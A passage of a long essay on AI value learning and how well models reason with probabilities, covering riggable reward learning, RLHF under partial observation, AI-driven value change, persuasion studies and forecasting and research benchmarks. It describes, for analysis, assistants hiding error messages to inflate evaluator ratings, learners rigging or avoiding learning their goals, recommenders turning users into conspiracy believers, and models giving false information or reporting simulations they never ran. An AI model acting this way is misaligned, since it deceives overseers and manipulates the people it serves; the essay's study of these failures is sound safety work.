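The repaired agent still goes wrong if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but acting without asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay at 50% each until it hears the answer. The martingale property prevents this for a Bayesian's ordinary beliefs. Armstrong wants the same to hold for values, a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". It requires that no action change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give any set of values later. The condition must also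 hold given any particular fact. Otherwise the agent might avoid a person who would tell it that the right goal is whichever is harder to achieve. That answer would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, even though cake and death would each still have an average probability of 50%. Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that met the full condition.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define two such faults. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. It is influenceable unless the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not control. Every riggable process is influenceable, but the reverse does not always hold.

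One example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. The child will get a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor. How much the child can influence the result by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

| What the parents would say | What the child controls by choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
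|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", independently and equally likely | The result if the parents disagree, but not the average | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | The result | Riggable |

In the last case, suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her in order to be given the easier goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. This is a certain loss, because asking her is worse under either goal, giving a banker 9 instead of 10 and a doctor 0 instead of 1.

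A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and either of its parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own undecided values, but −0.1 by the goal either parent would have given it.

The remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. Bostrom's sealed envelope does this, because someone wrote its contents beforehand. An AI told to serve whatever a person writes an hour from now could write the note itself. It would have no reason to do so if it were told to serve what the person would have written had nobody switched it on. But Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. To rule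 out rigging, designers would therefore have to get more right in advance, which later correction was supposed to make unnecessary.

A value learner that treats people's answers only as evidence has no reason to coach those answers. But if its model of people treats coached answers as independent, it can unintentionally mislead itself about what people value.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

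People often judge an AI's work without seeing all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects RLHF, the training method based on people's comparisons. In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages.

In an example with made-up numbers, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, doing nothing is worth 0, and failure is worth −10, or −11 if the assistant hides the errors, because hiding them makes the fault harder to repair. The evaluator sees only a log. When the log shows nothing, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure.

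| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1.1 |
| Tries, and reports any errors | −2 | −2 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −2.5 | 2.45 |

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore trains the assistant to maximise the last column, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant improves its score by making people overrate its work.

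A more suspicious evaluator would cause a different problem. If she thought a silent log meant a hidden failure 95% of the time, she would value doing nothing at about −10.5, hiding errors at about −2.2, and trying and reporting errors at −2. The assistant would then attempt an installation that wasn't worth attempting, to avoid leaving a silent log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the assistant does worse work to stop people underrating it. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, one problem or the other is unavoidable whenever none of the policies that look best are actually best.

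Telling the learner what the evaluator can see, and what she believes about the rest, often helps. This change produced the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. But a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The learner can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases from her feedback, not their separate values, even with a perfect model of her.

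Chatbots already receive feedback of this kind. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it has read. They also cite OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model, which found that o1 sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar explanation for flattery. Raters compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, so training can reward anything in an answer that wins the raters over, including praise, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission.

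### How far AI can move opinion

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much chatbots can change people's views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people recruited as persuaders moved the ratings by 4.7 points more than a chat about something else did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

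AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In another study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

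Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, let them get used to it for four weeks, and then divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

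On a yes-or-no version of one question, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, an estimate compatible with no effect, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue its position. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. The users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings changed their minds no more than the rest. People rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

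The small covert effect is reassuring about secret propaganda, but a value learner's situation would be more like the open conversation. It has to raise the subjects it needs people's views on, and it would often record their answers immediately, when its influence was strongest. If it had argued for one side, its data could be off by 20 points. It could reduce the error by asking again some months later, or by comparing the answers with those of people it had not spoken to. Researchers in both experiments also told the AI to persuade people. A value learner doesn't need that instruction, but training it on people's approval could teach it to persuade anyway.

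People may not notice if this happens. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much the other person felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Feedback from these participants would have done little to discourage false claims.

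### When the values themselves change

If people's values change for reasons unconnected with the AI, a Bayesian learner can follow the changes, provided it allows for them. After 15 teas and five coffees, the learner from the first section put the odds that Ana preferred tea at 22,000 to 1. If her taste then reversed, it would take about 22 more drinks to bring the odds back to even, because the learner assumes that her taste never changes. A learner that allowed a 5% chance of a reversal before each drink would start each drink with odds of at most 19 to 1, and three coffees in a row would lead it to think she probably preferred coffee. This learner always has more to find out, so it keeps some of the reason to defer that a learner that assumes fixed values eventually loses.

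A harder case arises when the AI causes the change. Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, Bob doesn't want his AI to show him conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it would turn him into a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. Over three steps, an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets

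−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so it makes him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks over the long term have a similar objective.

Judging everything by Bob's original values would protect him, but if he had been a believer when the AI arrived, the AI would keep him a believer for life, even if he began to have doubts. Original values can also be a poor guide to a person's welfare. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his ambition would urge him on and keep him miserable.

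Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing values should count. They find that each rule either encourages influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. Under the most cautious rule, the AI may influence someone only if every version of the person it could bring about would think the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. In Bob's case, that means the AI must do nothing. They also show that we can't tell which rule is right from the numbers alone, because a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. The conference abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of values, and argues that AI should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind.

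Dearnaley accepts that value learning has a serious gap. An AI whose goal is to give people what they want, whatever that is, can achieve it by making them want something easier to provide. An AI would normally protect its goal from change, but that doesn't prevent this, because the goal stays the same when people's wants change. Dearnaley compares the AI to someone who aims to wear the latest fashions and so replaces their wardrobe every year.

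Dearnaley considers several repairs and finds problems with each. Values frozen when superintelligence arrived would give little guidance on technologies nobody had yet imagined. The AI could try to work out what people would have wanted without its influence, but it would soon have affected almost everything in their lives. A ban on methods that damage people, such as terror or addiction, would still leave the AI free to shape education and culture. Genetic engineering and brain implants would widen the range of possible values much further. He tentatively favours adding a pull back toward present values, or toward the part of them that people inherit genetically, but admits that it is presumptuous for one generation to fix this for all later ones.

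### What a learner infers from people who disagree

A learner with many principals may combine their answers as if they all came from one person. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and co-workers on what RLHF does when the algorithm lacks relevant information, such as who gave which answer. A small calculation shows how combining answers this way can go wrong.

A canteen's AI is choosing between a peanut dish and a plain one. Of the diners, 90% prefer the peanut dish by half a unit, and the other 10% are allergic and prefer the plain dish by ten units. If they are all Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first group picks peanuts 62% of the time and the second almost never, so 56% of all choices are for peanuts. A learner that treats these as one person's choices infers a preference for peanuts of

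ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24 units

The true average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55, which favours the plain dish. More data would only make the learner more confident in its estimate of 0.24. The learner underweights the allergic diners' dislike because nobody can reject a dish more than 100% of the time, so a dislike of ten units affects the total barely more than a dislike of five.

When there are more than two options and people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the options by their overall share of wins. The learner is in effect combining people's preferences with the Borda count, a voting method that nobody chose for it and in which adding or removing one option can reverse the order of two others.

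If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can model the diners separately and discover the allergy. It still needs a rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's, and it can't get that rule from their choices. A diner who reliably picks the plain dish may care about it intensely, or may care only a little and seldom make mistakes. The choices would look the same either way, so a learner that treated consistency as intensity would give the most weight to the most consistent people. With an allergy, the learner can use medical knowledge to judge how much the choice matters. It has no comparable test for disagreements about religion or politics, and people also disagree about how to settle those.

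### Is the basin broad?

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, the alignment writer Wei Dai questions whether anyone knows that human values have such a basin. He starts from Christiano's claim that a corrigible AI needs only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences. Wei Dai points out that those preferences may themselves be a distorted version of what the overseer would want if they saw things correctly. The overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, admire moral certainty, or choose advisers who agree with them. They may also be careless about unfamiliar dangers, such as messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them.

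An AI that served such a person faithfully would be safe only if the two together moved toward better values. Wei Dai doesn't rule this out, but he asks how anyone could find out and how sure developers should be before relying on it. He adds that a broad basin, if it exists, would attract both ambitious value learners and corrigible AIs, which removes one of Christiano's reasons for preferring corrigibility.

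Optimists can reply that convergence needs only a direction of improvement, not a single end point, as in Dearnaley's case of two slightly different ways of being aligned. This is a good answer for gross errors, since people who disagree about religion can still agree that an AI should stop lying to them, and the AI can stop without knowing which of them is right.

The reply is weaker when the people judging the direction are part of the problem. Someone who dislikes objections will count it as an improvement when their AI gets better at screening them out. Small changes can also add up. If each generation approved changes that kept 95% of its values, and the changes never cancelled out, only about 8% of the original values would remain after 50 generations. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay asks whether a process like this could lead to an outcome that people today would rightly reject. Carroll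 and colleagues' most cautious rule would prevent this by requiring every version of a person to approve, but Bob's case shows how quickly that rule can leave an AI with nothing useful to do.

Another commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and thin in others. In this view, an AI that tried to work out values roughly as people do could correct itself, because it is harder to get broad principles of learning wrong than particular moral questions. Wei Dai answered that at most three people in the world were working full-time on how to improve such principles, or on people's preferences about their own preferences, in connection with AI risk. He also saw one possible advantage in ambitious value learning. If the AI recorded what it had inferred about how people want their values to change, people could examine the record and might notice in time that those wishes were unsafe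 to follow.

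## How well the most capable AI systems reason with probabilities

Some AI systems already outperform experts at parts of mathematics and science, so researchers can use them to test the claim that such ability requires good Bayesian reasoning. A system that beat experts at a task while misjudging the evidence the task supplied would be a counterexample for that kind of task. Researchers can ask a model for its probabilities and compare them with the correct ones, or they can infer from its performance how well it must have weighed the evidence.

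### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any further training. In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that this ability, in-context learning, is a form of Bayesian inference. The text a model trains on follows many different patterns, and to predict the next word well, the model has to judge which pattern a prompt is following. *Everything Is Prediction* expresses the ideal prediction as a weighted average:

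P(next word | prompt) = Σ over patterns of P(next word | pattern) × P(pattern | prompt)

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Tokyo: Japan, Paris: France, Cairo:". The prompt might come from a list of capitals and their countries, or from some other kind of text. If the odds that it comes from such a list start at 1 to 100, and each completed pair is 20 times as probable in the list as in other text, the two pairs raise the odds to 4 to 1. The model should then give "Egypt" a probability of about 80%.

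Training pushes a model toward such predictions because they give the lowest average loss. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant learned to approximate a posterior for the same reason. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* adds that a Bayesian predictor adapts faster, on average, than any other predictor to tasks like those it was trained on. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result concerns an ideal predictor and artificial text with a known structure, so it doesn't prove that a model handles ordinary prompts this way.

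When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses, researchers can test real models for two signs of Bayesian reasoning. The first is that the order doesn't affect the model's predictions. A model that initially gives every possible bias of a coin equal probability should, after seven heads in ten tosses, give heads a probability of 8/12, or 67%, on the next toss, whatever order the heads came in. The second is the martingale property, which means that the possible next estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the current one. In this example, another head would raise the estimate to 69.2% and a tail would lower it to 61.5%, which average out to 67% because heads is twice as likely as tails. If a model instead moved to 75% after a head and 60% after a tail, the average would be 70%, so the model would not be Bayesian.

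In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran three experiments of this kind and found that language models violated the martingale property. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink as a Bayesian's would when they saw more data. These failures rule out an exact match to Bayes's rule, which no physical computer could achieve anyway, but the argument for optimism depends only on an approximate match.

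### Learning a traveller's tastes

Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested updating on a task that resembles value learning. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, first released in 2025, a language model recommends flights to a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it picks one of three flights that differ in features such as price and number of stops, and is then told which one the traveller wanted. A Bayesian program improved steadily over the rounds. The language models improved much less than the program did, and also less than human participants did.

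Qiu and colleagues then trained some models on recommendations from an assistant that always chose the right flight, and others on recommendations from the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The models trained on the program's guesses did better, and they also improved at tasks they hadn't trained on, such as shopping. This may be because the guesses show how much can be inferred from a few choices, whereas a right answer just shows what one traveller wants.

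These results suggest that developers can teach a model to update on evidence about preferences. But the program's hypothesis space included the simulated traveller's tastes, an advantage that no designer of a value learner can count on.

### Updating with time to think

More recent models do much better if they can reason before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models from several developers, though not the strongest models of late 2026.

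They first looked for contradictions that would expose a model to a Dutch book. For example, a model might say that a film has a 20% chance of an approval rating of at least 95%, but only a 15% chance of at least 90%. A bookmaker could sell the model a $1 ticket on the first event for 20 cents and buy one from it on the second for 15 cents. The model would lose at least 5 cents, because the second ticket pays out whenever the first one does.

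When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, they found contradictions in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. A value learner that served people through many separate conversations could therefore act on a different estimate of their values in each one. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI scientists keep an explicit record of their beliefs, which people could also inspect.

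The test of updating used invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The model received a prior and a full description of how each protein would affect the results. It then chose experiments one at a time to identify an unknown protein, and gave its posterior after each one.

A formula gives the exact posterior in the simple worlds, but in the hard ones the only practical method is to simulate the experiments many times. The table compares the models with a program that updated using these methods.

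| Conditions | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple worlds, answering at once | Five open models | By the end, the right protein had at least 30 percentage points less probability than in the program's posterior |
| Simple worlds, reasoning first | Three of the same models | Posteriors close to exact; the larger Gemma 4 identified proteins as well as the program |
| Hard worlds, reasoning first | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large errors |
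| Hard worlds, reasoning first and running code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Posteriors close to the program's, and equally good at identifying proteins |

In the hard worlds, models that could not run code recognised that they needed a simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation without being told which method to use.

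Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals. They applied Bayes's rule to each model's own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal, then compared the result with the model's beliefs. Reasoning again made the models' beliefs much more consistent with Bayes's rule, and the larger Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

This pattern fits Dearnaley's expectation that an AI scientist would use statistical tools for its slower, more deliberate thinking. It also shows that tests of quick answers can be misleading, since a model that fails one may be able to calculate the right posterior when it has time and a computer.

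But the protein test gives the AI system every hypothesis, the prior and how each hypothesis produces evidence, which are the hardest parts of the problem in value learning. A learner that applied Bayes's rule perfectly would still buy Tom cigarettes if its model of people left out craving.

### Calibration and forecasting

Calibration depends on sound starting assumptions as well as correct arithmetic. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but noticeably less so after the later training that turned it into an assistant.

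Forecasting is a harder test, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 90% about events that happen 80% of the time. Their score is

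0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17

If they had said 80%, they would have scored 0.16. Their overconfidence worsens their score by only 0.01, and they still do far better than a perfectly calibrated forecaster who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones and always says 50%.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events. Lower scores are better. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reports a gap of 0.017, which the institute projected AI would close in November 2026.

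The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The equivalent figures for the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system searches for current information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement than extrapolating a series of economic data.

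The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of different questions.
- *The copier line* calculates that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much toward their overall score as their 521 questions about data.
- Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that most of the resolved questions looked only a short way ahead.
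- A system can score well on a market question by copying the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, from June 2026, the forecasting firm Vaticinus estimated that leading models added almost nothing to that price, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round available for comparison.

The last objection matters most for Bayesian reasoning. If traders have already weighed the evidence and settled on 80%, a model that copies their estimate will be as accurate as they are without weighing any evidence itself. Nobody runs a market on what a particular person wants, so a value learner couldn't copy its estimates from one.

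The forecasting site Metaculus offers a more direct comparison because ten professional forecasters compete against AI systems there in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
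| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still individually beat every bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten positions.

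AI systems can therefore weigh evidence about public events roughly as well as very skilled people. This gives Dearnaley some support, because AI systems improved at forecasting over the same period as they improved at mathematics. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems, but Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models are only about six months behind.

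Alexander also lists conditional forecasts as an unsolved challenge. These are estimates of how likely one event would be if another happened, such as a stock market crash if a certain party won an election. A value learner needs such forecasts whenever it considers a plan, since it has to predict how people would react if it carried the plan out. Most plans are never carried out, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts about them were right.

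### Mathematics and cryptography

AI's most striking achievements of 2026 are in fields where people or computers can check an answer exactly. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that another AI system proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on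 FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

These results show that AI can find answers that experts had missed. They reveal little about calibration, though, because checking removes the wrong answers no matter how confident the AI was in them. To judge its calibration, mathematicians would also need to know about those wrong answers and how confident the AI was in each.

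The successes do show that the AI wasn't guessing blindly. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Something must have steered the search toward promising candidates. That steering is the kind of Bayes-structure Yudkowsky describes, but a good ranking of the candidates would have been enough to provide it.

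Cryptography gives similar evidence. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, so the AI must have been fairly good at choosing which ideas to pursue. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. They could judge the attack by its mathematics without trusting the AI's confidence in it.

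A system with these abilities could be dangerous even if it was poorly calibrated. Someone breaking into computer systems, for example, gets clear feedback because an attack either works or doesn't. This is evidence that superhuman capability doesn't require good Bayesian reasoning in fields where results can be checked reliably, although nobody has shown that these particular systems are bad at such reasoning.

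### Choosing experiments

Machine-learning research is closer to ordinary science, because each experiment uses limited resources and the researcher has to decide which ones are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI makes these decisions on eight tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

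Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared the AI with the best expert on each. Their main measure is how much less computing the AI needs to reach the same score. If an expert took 40 hours and the AI reached the same score in about 17, the AI would be 2.3 times as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, scored 0.07. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

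This is the best evidence so far that AI can outdo experts at a skill that Dearnaley considers central to science. Opus 5.5 would have used up its 40 hours if it had repeatedly chosen worthless experiments. To be so efficient, it must have acted on fairly good estimates of what would work, even if it never stated them as probabilities. Nayebi's results support this conclusion, since good decisions over a wide range of costs require fairly accurate beliefs.

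But Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher makes a change that has no effect and compares one new run with one old one, the new run will be at least one point better about 24% of the time. Out of 20 useless changes, about five would look like improvements of that size. A good Bayesian would give such results little weight rather than accept them all and build on changes that did nothing.

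So a model can roughly match or exceed the best experts' efficiency while being worse than them at one basic part of weighing evidence. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.7 times the experts' efficiency on the seven tasks it attempted, though the interval, from 0.8 to 3.8, includes equality. Its weakness may have done little harm here because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, reliable scores. It could do much more harm in a clinical trial or a survey, where results vary more and repeating the study is expensive.

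Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested how much the models depended on clear feedback by hiding the scoring method for four of the tasks and telling the models only that there would be a final score. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts had known the scoring method, so the lower figures don't show how the models would compare with people who hadn't. A value learner would always lack clear feedback, because nobody could score how well it had understood its principals.

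Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models' predictions directly. They took 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs, showed models what the researcher had tried before, and asked them to predict the next score. They measured each error relative to how much the scores in that run usually changed. Predicting no change in the score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation made an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The models had closed about half the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

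This result fits the idea that the models make real but imperfect inferences about what experiments will show. It also suggests that comparing how well models predict results with how efficiently they choose experiments could detect inference that verbal questions miss. Making the reasoning more explicit may improve efficiency. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval ranged from a 14% loss to more than a doubling.

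### Open-ended research

Models do worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models' abilities. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

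Answers may be missing because the models couldn't solve the problems or because they reached the length limit. Counting the missing answers couldn't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict them, but checking whether the failed runs had reached the limit could have. A value learner could make the same kind of mistake by treating an effect of its own questionnaire as something people wanted.

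Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

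Poor updating could cause these faults, but so could other things. A model that sticks with its first attempt may be overconfident, or its training may have rewarded finishing quickly. A model can also weigh evidence well and still write a report that buries the main point. Epoch's test therefore shows that the models are unreliable at open-ended research, but not how much of this is due to poor reasoning about probabilities.

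AI systems are also weak at inventing hypotheses, which Dearnaley counts among the abilities an AI scientist must have. In another Epoch test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions in TasteVal and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either, so combining known methods was enough to match or beat the experts on those tasks.

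*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Models that reasoned before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than those that didn't. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that a suspected effect doesn't exist), while human researchers did so more freely. A value learner with the same limitation would never consider that a choice might reveal nothing about what the person wants, as when Tom smokes out of habit, so it would infer a preference from everything he did.

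AI agents can be good at correcting themselves when the evidence is easy to check. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Most of the studies were about small language models, so the agents could test any result by running code. Maier concludes that the agents checked results reliably when they ran code but had few new ideas.

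*测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the group Free Systems in which judges compared AI research proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of political economy, without knowing which was which. The judges preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred GPT-6.2 Astra's 93% of the time. For research questions, no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons, and of all the models tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder.

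A good research design has to separate cause from coincidence, which is close to what Dearnaley means by Bayesian reasoning. Choosing a research question also requires judging what other people will find worth knowing. GPT-6.2 Astra was far better than Snyder at designing research but no better at choosing questions, so a system can reason very well about the evidence in a field without understanding equally well what the people in it value.

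## Whether skill at inference would be applied to values

If Dearnaley is right, a gap like the one between GPT-6.2 Astra's research designs and its research questions would not last long in a value learner, because the faults people fear in value learning would also ruin an AI's research. In a comment under *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, he gives three examples: trusting a model outside the range where it works, being misled by the highest of many noisy estimates, and failing to cope when the basic concepts of a subject change. He would leave such problems to the researchers who make AI more capable. He thinks anyone who sees an obvious way for a value learner to go wrong should also explain why the AI wouldn't notice and correct it.

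### Models and concepts that stop working

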